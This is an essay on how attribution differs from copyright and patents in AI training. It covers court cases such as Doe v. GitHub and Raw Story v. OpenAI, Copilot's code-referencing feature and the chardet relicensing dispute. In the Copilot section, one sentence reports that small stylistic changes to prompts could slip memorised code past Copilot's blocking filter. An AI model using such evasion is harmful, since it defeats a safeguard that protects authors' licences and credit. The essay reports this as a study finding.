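# Attribution and intellectual property in AI training: why credit can matter where copyright does not apply

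## What attribution, copyright and patents each protect

Attribution means naming the people or works from which something came. Copyright lets an owner stop others from copying or adapting a work. A patent lets an owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention. People often confuse the three, which did little harm while the same acts tended to breach all of them. But an AI developer can respect every copyright and patent involved and still leave authors without credit. Developers train AI systems on open-source programs, research papers and answers from public forums, and many of the people who wrote these never expected money but did expect their names to stay attached to their work.

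Copyright, patents and attribution can each apply to a different part of the same work. In 2017 eight researchers working at Google described the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. The wording and figures of their paper, Vaswani, Shazeer, Parmar and colleagues' *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), are under copyright. In a notice at the head of the paper, Google, rather than the researchers, permits journalists and scholars to reproduce the tables and figures if they give proper attribution. The method is in a US patent, Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues' *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2020), which names the same eight people as inventors and Google as the owner. The code is in a public repository called tensor2tensor. Its index page on ecosyste.ms, *tensorflow / tensor2tensor*, lists the Apache 2.0 open-source licence and 4,111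 commits (saved changes) by 255 authors. The eight researchers owe their standing as the people who came up with the transformer to colleagues who cite the paper.

### Expression, inventions and ideas

At the centre of the paper is one line of mathematics:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Each word in a sentence gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies one word's query by the keys of the other words, divides by a scaling factor, turns the results into weights that add up to one (the softmax step) and takes the weighted average of the values. Google's copyright gives it no control over this calculation. Section 102(b) of the US copyright statute excludes ideas, processes, methods of operation, principles and discoveries from protection, however an author describes them. Copyright protects the expression, meaning the particular sentences, diagram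 and source code as written.

In Baker v. Selden (1879), the Supreme Court distinguished what copyright protects from what patents protect. Selden had written a book explaining a new bookkeeping system. His copyright covered the explanation, but his widow could not use it to stop a rival from selling ledgers arranged on much the same system, because controlling the system would have required a patent. In *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026), Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes widely used public licences, applies the same distinction to AI. It argues that models extract facts, patterns and statistical relationships, which nobody owns, just as nobody owns the idea of a story about people fighting in space. This reasonably describes most of what a finished model contains. It describes the training process less well, because developers copy whole works to train models, and Creative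 Commons concedes that models sometimes memorise and repeat passages.

Unlike copyright, patents can protect how things work, but they don't protect the underlying mathematics either. US law allows patents on processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter. Courts exclude laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas, and these exclusions cover mathematical formulas. Under the Supreme Court's test in Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank (2014), a judge first asks whether a patent claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, the claim must add an "inventive concept", and running the idea on an ordinary computer does not qualify.

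The transformer patent follows this pattern. Its claims, the numbered sentences that define what the owner can stop others from doing, do not include the equation itself. The first claim covers a system of computers and storage devices whose instructions implement a neural network with a particular kind of decoder, the part that produces the output. For each output position, the decoder must derive a query, keys and values from the preceding positions. Someone who runs a network with every listed part may infringe that claim even if they have never seen the paper, but writing the equation on a blackboard does not infringe it. Although the patent office granted the patent, a court could still find the claims invalid under Alice.

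In most countries, an inventor who publishes before filing for a patent loses the right to one, a rule that copyright does not have. Google first filed on 23 May 2017, twenty days before the paper's date of 12 June. The US patent term runs for 20 years from the first full application, which Google filed in May 2018, so this patent can last until May 2038. If the paper counts as a work made for hire, meaning employees wrote it as part of their jobs, its copyright lasts until the end of 2112.

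Patent law has its own form of attribution. The Paris Convention, the main treaty on industrial property, gives inventors the right to be named in the patent, and in the United States naming the wrong inventors can invalidate it. Being named does not itself give an inventor a share of the property. Patents also cite earlier work. The patent by Shazeer and colleagues, for example, lists a 2014 paper by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio that brought attention into machine translation. These citations are there to record prior art, the earlier public work that an examiner uses to check that an invention is new and not obvious, rather than to thank anyone. Asterisks mark the papers that the examiner cited.

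No copyright or patent rule required the credit that *Attention Is All You Need* gives. It cites the 2014 paper and acknowledges that an existing technique, dot-product attention, is identical to its own apart from the scaling factor. Vaswani and colleagues claim only that, to the best of their knowledge, their model is the first of its kind to rely entirely on self-attention, which relates the positions of a single sequence to one another. A footnote divides the credit among the eight authors. For example, Niki Parmar designed and tested many variants of the model, and Llion Jones wrote the initial codebase.

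Scholarly attribution covers ideas, whether or not anyone owns the text. Mathematicians who use one of Euler's theorems still name him, though he died in 1783. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) describes citation in research as a social norm that rests on courtesy, reputation and institutional guidelines, and that does not necessarily carry legal repercussions. Some repercussions do exist under US federal policy on research misconduct, which defines plagiarism to include taking another person's ideas without credit. A researcher found to have committed misconduct can lose their funding. But the policy applies to federally funded research, which ordinarily excludes a company selling a chatbot. It also doesn't give the person whose idea was taken a right to sue, only a way to complain to an institution, which then decides the case.

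The entries for copyright and patents below follow US law.

| | Copyright | Patent | Scholarly attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Original expression: wording, images, code as written | The invention, as the claims define it | Credit for ideas and results as well as wording |
| For how long | The author's life plus 70 years; for works made for hire, 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first | 20 years from the first full application, if the owner pays the fees | No fixed end, though common knowledge stops needing a citation |
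| Who can enforce it | The owner, often a publisher or employer, in court | The owner, often an employer, in court | Journals, employers, funders and peers |
| Can it be sold? | Yes | Yes, though the inventors' names stay on it | No |
| Effect of independent discovery | Defeats the claim | Generally no defence | Leaves a duty to cite the earlier work |

As the last row shows, copyright, patents and attribution treat independent work differently. Copyright forbids copying, so two people who independently write the same sentence both own what they wrote. A developer whose model trained on a text will struggle to use this defence, since the model had access to the text. Under patent law, independent invention is mostly no defence, though the US has a narrow exception for businesses that were already using the invention commercially at least a year earlier. In scholarship, a researcher who proves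 a result alone and then finds it in a 1987 paper cites that paper, which has priority.

It is often impossible to tell whether a model recalled an argument from its training data or worked it out afresh. The difference can decide a copyright case, but it hardly matters for citation, because whoever publishes the argument should look for earlier work and cite it either way.

### Moral rights, and Dastar

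One part of copyright law, known as moral rights, covers attribution. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors the right to claim authorship of their work and to object to changes that would harm their honour or reputation. Authors keep these rights even after they sell the economic ones. In principle, a novelist who has sold all her economic rights to a publisher can still insist on having her name on the cover.

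In practice the right is weaker than it sounds. *ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, notes that even in continental Europe, where moral rights are strongest, employers and clients get round them with non-disclosure agreements, work-for-hire arrangements and contract terms that bar creative workers from claiming their contribution. International enforcement is also weak, because the TRIPS agreement, which lets governments enforce most of the Berne Convention through the World Trade Organization, excludes Article 6bis.

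The United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989 and took the position that its existing law already did enough. The following year Congress added a moral right for visual art alone, which leaves out books, articles and software. The right covers paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and photographs made for exhibition, but only if they exist as a single copy or in a signed and numbered edition of 200 or fewer. Artists can waive it in writing, and it is subject to fair use.

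Trademark law seemed to be a substitute until the Supreme Court decided Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox in 2003. Fox had let the copyright lapse on its television series about the Second World War, which was based on Dwight Eisenhower's memoir. Dastar bought tapes of the series, edited them and sold the result as its own production without saying where the footage came from. Fox could not sue for copying the series, so it sued under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which forbids a false designation of the "origin" of goods.

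The Court ruled for Dastar, holding that "origin" means the producer of the physical goods, and Dastar had produced the tapes it sold. Reading the word to cover the author of the ideas or content inside would, the Court said, create "a species of mutant copyright law" with no expiry date. The Court also declined to make sellers trace all of a work's sources, which it compared to a search for "the source of the Nile and all its tributaries". A film, for example, may draw on an opera that draws on a novella. A model trained on billions of documents has far more sources to trace than a war documentary. The ruling left some room for false-advertising claims against a seller who misdescribes what a product contains, but not for a general right to credit. Section 1202 of the copyright statute is now the closest US law comes to such a right. It protects the names and notices attached to a work,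 and programmers rely on it in Doe v. GitHub.

Even a strong moral right would do little about training, because it covers the work itself and not what a reader or a machine learns from it. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, looked for a rule that does more in forty statutes, court decisions and policy documents issued between 2019 and mid-2026. Most came from the United States and the European Union, with some from Britain, China and international bodies. None created a general duty towards authors to acknowledge the use of their works in AI training. He chose the documents for their relevance, so he could have missed a national rule, but an important duty in the US or the EU would have been hard to miss. The closest rule he describes is the EU AI Act's requirement that developers publish a summary of their training content, which helps regulators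 more than any particular author.

### When a licence's attribution term binds

Many authors who publish for free try to secure credit through a licence. All six Creative Commons licences require credit, as do nearly all open-source licences. These terms are legally enforceable, but their force comes from copyright and is subject to its limits.

Anyone who copies, adapts or distributes a copyrighted work needs the owner's permission unless the law makes an exception. An open licence gives that permission to everybody in advance, on terms such as keeping the author's name and the copyright notice. A user who ignores those terms is acting without permission, which is ordinary infringement. A US appeals court confirmed this in Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), where a company had taken files from an open-source model-railway project and dropped the authors' names. The court held that the authors could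 enforce their terms through copyright even though they had charged nothing.

If a user copies no protected expression, or if an exception covers the copying, the user does not need the licence's permission and its terms do not apply. Fair use is one such exception. It permits some copying of protected works without the owner's consent, and under the US statute it is not infringement. The current Creative Commons licences include a provision that users need not comply with their terms where an exception applies.

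A company that ships a modified version of Tensor2tensor distributes protected expression, so it needs the Apache licence and must keep the notices. A company that copies the repository to train a coding model needs the licence, and must keep the notices, only if the training is not fair use. A programmer who reads the paper and writes her own attention layer from scratch copies no expression, so she does not need a copyright licence. The patent could still apply to her code, because Apache 2.0 licenses the contributors' relevant patents only to users of the licensed code. A researcher who publishes an improvement on the method cites the 2017 paper, whether or not copyright or the patent applies.

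A finding of fair use covers only the use that the court examined. If the coding model later outputs a long stretch of somebody's program, that is a new copy that needs its own justification, and the licence may well govern it. An author might also argue that the user accepted the licence as a contract, so the promise of credit is enforceable even if copyright law permits the use. But US courts are often unreceptive to contract claims that closely resemble copyright claims. In 2022, the Second Circuit rejected one from the lyrics site Genius, which had sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms of service.

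### Fair use in training, as of December 2026

Much of what licences can do for credit depends on whether training is fair use. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported in November that US courts had not settled this question. Judges weigh four factors, which do not include whether the user named the author: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market.

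EU law leaves a similar gap through exceptions to copyright. The 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining by research organisations, and by everyone else unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form. Neither exception requires users to name the source. The directive's exception for teaching does, so the drafters knew they could require it.

Two California rulings of June 2025 favoured the developers. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). In the same week, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had presented no evidence of it. Authors with better evidence could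 get a different ruling from the same judge.

The first appellate ruling went the other way. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judgment. To train its system, ROSS commissioned about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from judicial opinions, and the contractors took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes. The trial court found it beyond reasonable dispute that they had copied 2,243 headnotes. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld that court's ruling. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the panel that the headnotes are original enough for copyright and that the use was not fair, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material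 for a highly similar purpose.

Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* notes that the decision was the first by a US appeals court to address fair use in AI training. The decision matters beyond the two competitors because ROSS's product never showed anyone a headnote. It answered questions with passages from judicial opinions, which anyone may use, so the infringement lay entirely in what ROSS used for training.

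It is less clear how far the ruling extends to chatbots. The system found existing text and wrote none of its own, and the trial judge had limited his decision to such non-generative systems. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, thought the distinction murky because the judge gave little guidance on why it should matter. There is also a dispute about whether headnotes deserve protection at all. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), objects that the panel misapplied the "merger" doctrine, under which an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways merges with its expression and neither is protected. The objection has some weight because Westlaw instructs its editors to generally follow the court's language.

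Acknowledging Westlaw in each memo would not have made ROSS's copies lawful, because naming the source is no defence to infringement. Thomson Reuters owns the copyright in the headnotes, so its victory brought no credit to the editors who wrote them.

The case to watch is in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing a dozen or so combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked him in September to decide fair use without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. The companies argue that their models learn from the works and do not reproduce them, while the publishers argue that the companies copied the works without a license and that this copying yields competing products. According to *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026),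 by the Authors Guild, which is one of the plaintiffs, both sides had filed their last briefs by 24 November and the court had not yet scheduled a hearing. A win for the plaintiffs would give copyright owners bargaining power, but they might not use it to seek credit, since many of them are publishers, who can accept payment without requiring that writers be named.

### What attribution is for

After a workshop on AI in February 2026, Authors Alliance listed what people want from attribution: credit, provenance, discoverability, accountability, information about rights, and the courtesy of acknowledging a debt. Attribution can easily provide some of these without the others.

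Reward is the most tangible purpose of credit. Universities and funders award jobs, promotions and grants partly based on it, and Kochetkov repeats an old description of credit as "the currency of the realm" in science. A researcher's name has to appear where an employer or a committee will count it, so an acknowledgement that one person reads in a chat window adds nothing to a CV.

Reputation is a looser concept. It is what other people in a field believe about someone's work, and a programmer can earn it under a pseudonym without ever being paid. It depends on people noticing the name. A developer could publish every web address in its training data and still do little for anyone's reputation. Creative Commons points out that a list of millions of sites may help other developers but mean nothing to most users. More naming can even work against an author. Participants at the workshop described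 a model trained on Icelandic literature with the authors' names left in the data. It became very good at imitating particular authors, who had not wanted this. This is a single anecdote, but the explanation is plausible, since a name attached to text gives users a way to ask for more text like it.

Citations let readers who doubt a claim check whether the source supports it. The best source for this purpose is the one that settles the question, which may not be the one the model learned from. A chatbot that looks up a supporting article after composing its answer may help the reader a great deal, but it credits a writer who contributed nothing to the answer and doesn't name the person who did.

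Attribution can be a burden to the person named. Readers use an author's name to identify who should answer for a mistake, correct it or retract it. That works when the author made the claim, but when an AI system garbles a finding and attaches the researcher's name, she gets the blame for an error she did not make. Some authors would rather have no credit than be credited with a garbled version of their work.

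A link also sends readers to the source, where they may see an advertisement, subscribe, or stay to answer someone else's question. This traffic depends more on the click than on the name, and a reader who already has the answer has little reason to click. Hardinges and Bejan, quoted by Kochetkov, write that "a creator can be attributed and still lose the traffic that funded their work".

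## GitHub Copilot and the missing licence notices

Programmers who publish open-source code usually let anyone use it for free, as long as their names and the licence stay with it. In November 2022 a group of them sued GitHub, the largest host of open-source software, along with its owner Microsoft and its partner OpenAI. They alleged that Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, could reproduce their code without their names or the licence. The case, Doe v. GitHub, is a direct attempt to have a US court require AI developers to give credit. The programmers lost the central part of it on appeal in September 2026.

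### What the licences require

The MIT licence, the best-known permissive licence, lets anyone use, change and sell the code, provided that they include the copyright notice and the licence text in "all copies or substantial portions" of the software. A company can build MIT-licensed code into a product, charge for it and keep its own code secret. The Apache licence is similar but also requires people to mark the files they have changed.

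Copyleft licences require the notices and also restrict the terms on which people can redistribute the code. Anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code must offer recipients the source code and release the whole program under the GPL. The Lesser GPL, or LGPL, is a less restrictive version written for libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use. A closed commercial program may use an LGPL library, but anyone who distributes a modified version of the library must keep it under the LGPL.

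The people who drafted these licences were thinking of programmers who pass on whole programs or recognisable pieces of them. The MIT licence does not define how much code is "substantial"; a three-line loop surely doesn't qualify, but a fifty-line function might. The GPL's main duties begin only with distribution, so a company that modifies GPL code for internal use does not have to share the source. Training fits this scheme badly because the AI developer copies the code onto its own machines and then sells a service that writes other code, most of which resembles no single program.

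Notices also protect later users of the code by showing them the licence terms. If Copilot inserts forty lines of a GPL program into a company's closed-source product and omits the notice, the company may be infringing copyright without knowing it.

### Why a free licence is enforceable

Robert Jacobsen, a physicist, won Jacobsen v. Katzer, the 2008 case about model-railway files, only on appeal. He managed JMRI, a project whose volunteers write programs for running model trains from a computer. Matthew Katzer's company, which sold a competing program, took JMRI files that describe the decoder chips inside locomotives.

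The trial judge refused to order Katzer to stop. In his view, the licence gave everyone permission to copy, so a user who ignored its terms had at most breached a contract. A contract claim would have been worth very little to Jacobsen, because contract damages generally make up for lost money and he had been giving the files away.

The Federal Circuit reversed him, largely because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met its terms. Under California contract law, that phrase normally creates a condition, and copying that breaks a condition is an infringement, which a court can stop with an injunction. The judges also rejected the idea that free software developers have no economic interest in their work, since it can bring them users, a reputation and improvements from strangers. Katzer settled in 2010, agreeing to pay $100,000 and to stop using the files.

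Jacobsen could lay Katzer's files next to his own and point to the missing lines. Copilot's users seldom receive anything so easy to compare.

### The claims against Copilot

In October 2022 Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, complained publicly that Copilot was producing large chunks of his code with no attribution and no LGPL licence, even though he had turned on the setting meant to block public code. Alex Graveley, Copilot's creator, replied that the output was similar to Davis's code but different. The programmers' lawyers spent much of the next four years arguing about whether that difference mattered.

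The class-action lawyer Joseph Saveri and Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, filed the complaint a few weeks later. It contained about a dozen claims, including breach of the open-source licences, fraud, unfair competition and a trademark claim of the kind that Dastar had made difficult, but none for copyright infringement.

There were practical reasons for this omission, though it looks odd after Jacobsen. The owner of a US work has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and few open-source programmers register their work. An infringement claim would also have exposed the plaintiffs to a fair use defence. Most courts don't require registration for a claim under section 1202, the provision on copyright management information (CMI), and a court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation. In their complaint, the plaintiffs calculated a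 minimum award of $9 billion by assuming that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one offending output and that each output violated section 1202 in three ways.

Judge Jon Tigar of the federal court in northern California dismissed parts of the case in stages. In 2023 he found that the programmers had shown Copilot reproducing other people's code but not their own, so they could not claim damages. They then submitted examples involving their own code. In January 2024 he dismissed several state-law claims, including unfair competition and negligence, because federal copyright law displaces state claims that are in substance copyright claims. He also dismissed the section 1202 claim because the outputs in the new examples were not identical to the originals.

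The programmers tried again, citing a study of how language models memorise their training data. Tigar read the study as evidence against them because it suggested that Copilot rarely repeats memorised code in ordinary use, and does so mostly when a user gives it a long excerpt of the original. Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* (2024) reported that he dismissed the section 1202 claim for good that summer and struck out the requests for punitive damages and unjust enrichment. Two claims for breach of contract survived, one under the open-source licences. In September 2024 he allowed the programmers to appeal on section 1202 before a trial on the remaining claims.

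### Section 1202(b)

Congress passed section 1202 in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), when it was worried about how easily people could copy files online. As the law professor Dennis Crouch (2024) points out in *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, copyright management information (CMI) includes titles, authors' and owners' names and terms of use as well as the copyright notice, so it covers almost everything that an open-source licence tells users to keep.

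Section 1202(b) forbids three things, if the person doing them has no authority from the copyright owner or the law:

1. to "intentionally remove or alter" CMI;
2. to distribute CMI, knowing that someone has removed or altered it without authority;
3. to distribute or publicly perform works or copies of works, knowing the same.

For all three, a closing clause also requires that the person know, or in a civil case have reasonable grounds to know, that the act will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement.

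A plaintiff therefore has to prove two things about the defendant's state of mind: that the defendant removed the CMI on purpose or knew that somebody had, and that the defendant knew or had reason to know this would help or hide infringement. The Ninth Circuit applied the second requirement in Stevens v. CoreLogic (2018). Two photographers had sued a company whose software stripped their names from the metadata in property photographs. They lost because they could not identify any infringement that the missing metadata was likely to help or hide. The court held that a general possibility of future infringement was not enough.

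*How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024) describes the "identicality" requirement that Tigar applied, under which the work without the CMI has to be identical to the original. Cropping a photographer's signature off a picture plainly removes CMI, but painting the same scene without writing the photographer's name on the canvas does not, although the painting may infringe. Trial courts had disagreed about the cases in between. A court in Hawaii required identical works in a 2014 dispute over architects' drawings, while one in Texas refused to in 2020 because the word "identical" does not appear in the statute.

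In their *Appellants' Reply Brief*, Saveri, Young and Butterick (2025) argued the programmers' case against the requirement. Their argument has practical appeal because a near-copy can still be a copy in the rest of copyright law, while the requirement would let a defendant escape liability by renaming a variable. Language models routinely vary their wording, so AI developers could also rely on trivial differences that nobody had introduced on purpose. The Authors Guild and several publishers' associations supported the programmers.

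The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Public Knowledge, two groups that campaign for internet users' rights, opposed the programmers' reading. They argued that it would create a free-standing right of attribution that applied even to fair uses (EFF and Public Knowledge, 2025). A critic can lawfully quote a page of a novel, and seldom reproduces the copyright notice. If leaving out the notice counted as removing it, she could face a claim for at least $2,500. The groups also said that Congress wrote about works and copies of works, and did not mention new works that resemble older ones.

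The closing clause of section 1202(b) answers part of this objection. If the critic's quotation is fair use, and she has no reason to think that leaving out the notice will help others infringe, she isn't liable under any reading of "remove". EFF accepts that many fair users would win in the end. Its stronger point is that winning can be expensive. Courts often decide fair use late in a case, so a defendant facing large fixed penalties may pay to settle. The closing clause also limits what the programmers could have won. Even on their reading, section 1202 helps an author only where infringement is in prospect, so it could not secure credit for uses that are lawful throughout.

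Not everyone who cares about credit wanted section 1202 to provide it. Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work widely read, and a group of intellectual-property professors both backed the AI companies in outside briefs, which are listed on the *Doe 1 v. Github* page of ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI lawsuits.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The Ninth Circuit heard the case in San Francisco on 11 February 2026. Miller and Robertson (2026), in *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies*, described the panel as sceptical of the programmers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026), the judges asked both sides how to draw the legal lines.

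The appeals court upheld the dismissal on 16 September. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Eric Miller (2026) first accepted that the programmers had standing, meaning an injury real enough for a federal court to hear, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would harm them. He then decided the section 1202 claim on the words "remove or alter". Removing something means taking it off a copy that had it. The programmers themselves said that Copilot predicts the most likely next piece of code from patterns learned in training. Miller concluded that it creates new works "that never contained that information".

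The reasoning fits most of Copilot's output better than it fits the passages the programmers cared about most. Their complaint included outputs they called "essentially verbatim" copies of their code, and a verbatim copy is hardly a new work in ordinary copyright terms. Miller's reading still fits the verb "remove". A guest who recites a poem at dinner without naming the poet has been discourteous but has not removed a name from any copy of the poem. A programmer who finds her code in Copilot's output still has an infringement claim if she registers the code and the court rejects fair use. She cannot use section 1202 to avoid those obstacles, at least when she complains only about the output.

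Training data differs from output because a developer preparing code for training starts with files that contain names and notices. If it strips them, it has removed them in the plainest sense. The programmers also made this argument, but too late. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reported that the panel declined to consider the theory because they had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue it.

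*Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), written for EFF, called the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Doe v. GitHub* a big win for internet users and programmers, although the plaintiffs were programmers themselves. Anthropic cited the ruling the day after it was issued, in a suit by music publishers who accuse the company of removing copyright management information (CMI) from song lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

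The two contract claims remain. They put the programmers in roughly the position that the trial judge had tried to put Jacobsen in, suing for breach of contract over code that they gave away. Even if they prove a breach, they may struggle to put a monetary value on the missing attribution, and Tigar has already ruled that they cannot recover the defendants' profits.

### Is missing credit an injury?

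Raw Story, an American news site, and its sister site AlterNet sued OpenAI in February 2024. Like the programmers, they relied on section 1202 and did not allege infringement, but they complained about the training data from the start, which the programmers had not done. OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, an early language model, describes how the company collected web pages and extracted the main text of each article with two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper. Such programs discard menus and advertisements, and can also discard a byline or copyright line.

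Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the suit in November 2024 without ruling on the merits. She drew on a 2021 Supreme Court decision about the credit agency TransUnion, which had wrongly flagged 8,185 people in its files as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The Court let 1,853 of them seek damages because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. It rejected the others' claims because a false label that nobody had seen had not harmed them. McMahon applied the same reasoning to bylines missing from training files. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Raw Story Copyright, Training Lawsuit, for Now* (2024) summarised her decision as finding that removing authors' names without disseminating the articles was not enough of an injury. McMahon added that the publishers' real grievance was that OpenAI had used their articles without paying.

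Other judges in the same courthouse disagreed. Judge Jed Rakoff let a similar claim by The Intercept, another news site, go forward. Loeb & Loeb (2025), a law firm, reported his view that the harm was of a kind courts have long recognised in copyright suits. In April 2025 the Southern District of New York (2025) also found that several newspapers suing OpenAI had standing, though it held that the Daily News had stated a claim for removal and The New York Times had not.

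The Second Circuit revived the Raw Story suit on 4 December 2026 (Patton, 2026, *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*). The publishers can now amend their complaint. Raw Story (2026) called this a major victory in its own report but acknowledged that the court had not ruled on the merits.

The ruling helped authors who want credit less than it helped the publishers. Faisal (2026), in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*, reports that the judges split two to one. Judge Richard Wesley wrote for the majority that the text extraction the publishers described involved making unauthorised copies of the articles, an injury that courts have always heard cases about. He left open, "for another day", whether removing an author's name is an injury in itself. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered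 the same harm if every byline had stayed in place.

Jacobs has a point, because if the injury is the copying, a developer that preserved every name would have caused just as much of it. The publishers got a claim about credit into court by describing it as a claim about copying. The Ninth Circuit's view of standing comes closer to treating lost credit as a harm, since the programmers feared that Copilot would reproduce their code without attribution, but they went on to lose. Neither appeals court has decided whether stripping names from training data violates section 1202, and Raw Story's amended complaint may give the New York courts a chance to do so.

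### Copilot's code referencing

GitHub has partly addressed the problem with a code-referencing feature, which it announced in November 2022, the month of the lawsuit, and first released the following year. Users can set Copilot to block suggestions that match public code, or to allow them and show where the matching code appears.

According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot searches an index of public repositories on GitHub for text that matches a suggestion and some of the code around it, about 150 characters in all. If it finds a match, the user gets links to the files and the name of any licence GitHub has detected there. GitHub says fewer than one suggestion in a hundred has a match.

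A hundred and fifty characters is only three or four lines of code. The threshold is sensible for copyright purposes, because shorter snippets are often too commonplace to protect. However, the index excludes private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. Renaming variables can be enough to prevent a match. In 2022 Daphne Ippolito and colleagues at Google and several universities showed that users could get memorised code past Copilot's blocking filter by making small stylistic changes to their prompts. Davis reported that Copilot reproduced his LGPL code with the filter on, which suggests that this could also happen by accident.

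The feature finds public files that contain the same text as a suggestion, but it does not trace the suggestion to the data behind it. The difference is large for code because programmers copy from one another freely. When GitHub's Albert Ziegler examined about 450,000 suggestions made to the company's own staff in 2021, he found 41 clear recitations, each involving code that appeared in at least ten different files. A user who follows the links may therefore reach a copy whose owner has removed the original author's name.

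Even after a perfect match, a user who wants to comply with the MIT licence still has to open the link, decide whether the passage is substantial and paste the notice into her own project. These steps are a small chore for a programmer accepting one suggestion at a time, but they are less likely to be done when an AI agent writes several thousand lines overnight and records the matches in a log.

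### The chardet rewrite

Matching text doesn't help when new code shares almost no text with the old. This happened in March 2026 with chardet, a widely used Python library that guesses which character encoding a piece of text uses, so that accented letters and Chinese characters display properly. According to the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Mark Pilgrim created chardet in 2006 and released it under the LGPL, then withdrew from public life online in 2011. Dan Blanchard has handled every release since July 2012.

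Blanchard had wanted for more than a decade to get chardet into Python's standard library, the set of packages that comes with the language, but the LGPL was an obstacle. So he had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write a new version from scratch. He released it as chardet 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence, with the same name and commands for other programs to call. Blanchard says it runs 41 times faster than the old version and has about 22 files instead of 100.

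Pilgrim reappeared within days to object, in a post headed "No right to relicense this project". He argued that the LGPL requires modified versions to stay under the LGPL, and that calling the new version a complete rewrite changed nothing because the maintainers knew the original code so well. In *The relicensing of chardet*, Corbet (2026) identified the wider issue as whether programmers may use a language model to strip copyleft terms from code.

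Pilgrim's argument about exposure refers to clean-room development. One team studies a program and writes down what it does, and a second team that has never seen the code writes a replacement from the description. If the two programs are alike, the second team can show that it didn't copy. Blanchard could not offer that assurance because he had worked on the old code for over a decade, and he acknowledged that Claude had also been exposed to chardet. His account uses the transcripts to list each time Claude touched the old code during the rewrite.

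A clean room is a way of proving that nobody copied, but copyright doesn't require one. A programmer who has read the original infringes only if protected expression from it ends up in the new program. Blanchard checked for copying with JPlag, a tool that universities use to catch students who copy programming assignments. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* reports an average similarity of 0.04% to the old code. JPlag compares the sequence of operations in two programs, so renaming variables doesn't hide copying. It is weaker at detecting a borrowed overall design, which copyright can sometimes protect. The figure therefore makes line-by-line copying very unlikely but doesn't quite rule out an infringement claim.

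Richard Fontana, a lawyer who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, said he saw no basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to carry the LGPL. In the comment, which Willison (2026) reposted on 27 March, Fontana said that as far as he knew no one, including Pilgrim, had identified any copyrightable material surviving from the earlier versions. If he is right, neither the LGPL nor its requirement to keep Pilgrim's notice ever applied to the new version.

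The MIT licence on the new version may also be hard to enforce. The US Copyright Office holds that a person who only writes prompts is not the author of what an AI system produces. Blanchard also wrote a design document and directed the work, but a court might still find that much of the code has no human author and therefore no copyright. Anyone could then copy those parts without keeping Blanchard's name on them either.

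If no protected expression survived, Pilgrim has no copyright claim, but the professional duty to credit earlier work remains. By the standard that scholars apply to one another, chardet 7.0.0 should include a clear acknowledgement of him, because its users came to it through a name and a set of commands that he established. Pilgrim would owe Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, an acknowledgement too, because his library was a port of one of Mozilla's, as the open-source lawyer Heather Meeker notes in *The Chardet Controversy*. According to ShiftMag, Blanchard's mistake was to keep the name instead of starting a separate project. A separate project would have been cleaner, although much of the name's reputation is due to Blanchard, who has made nearly 700 commits to chardet, while the next most active contributor has made 48.

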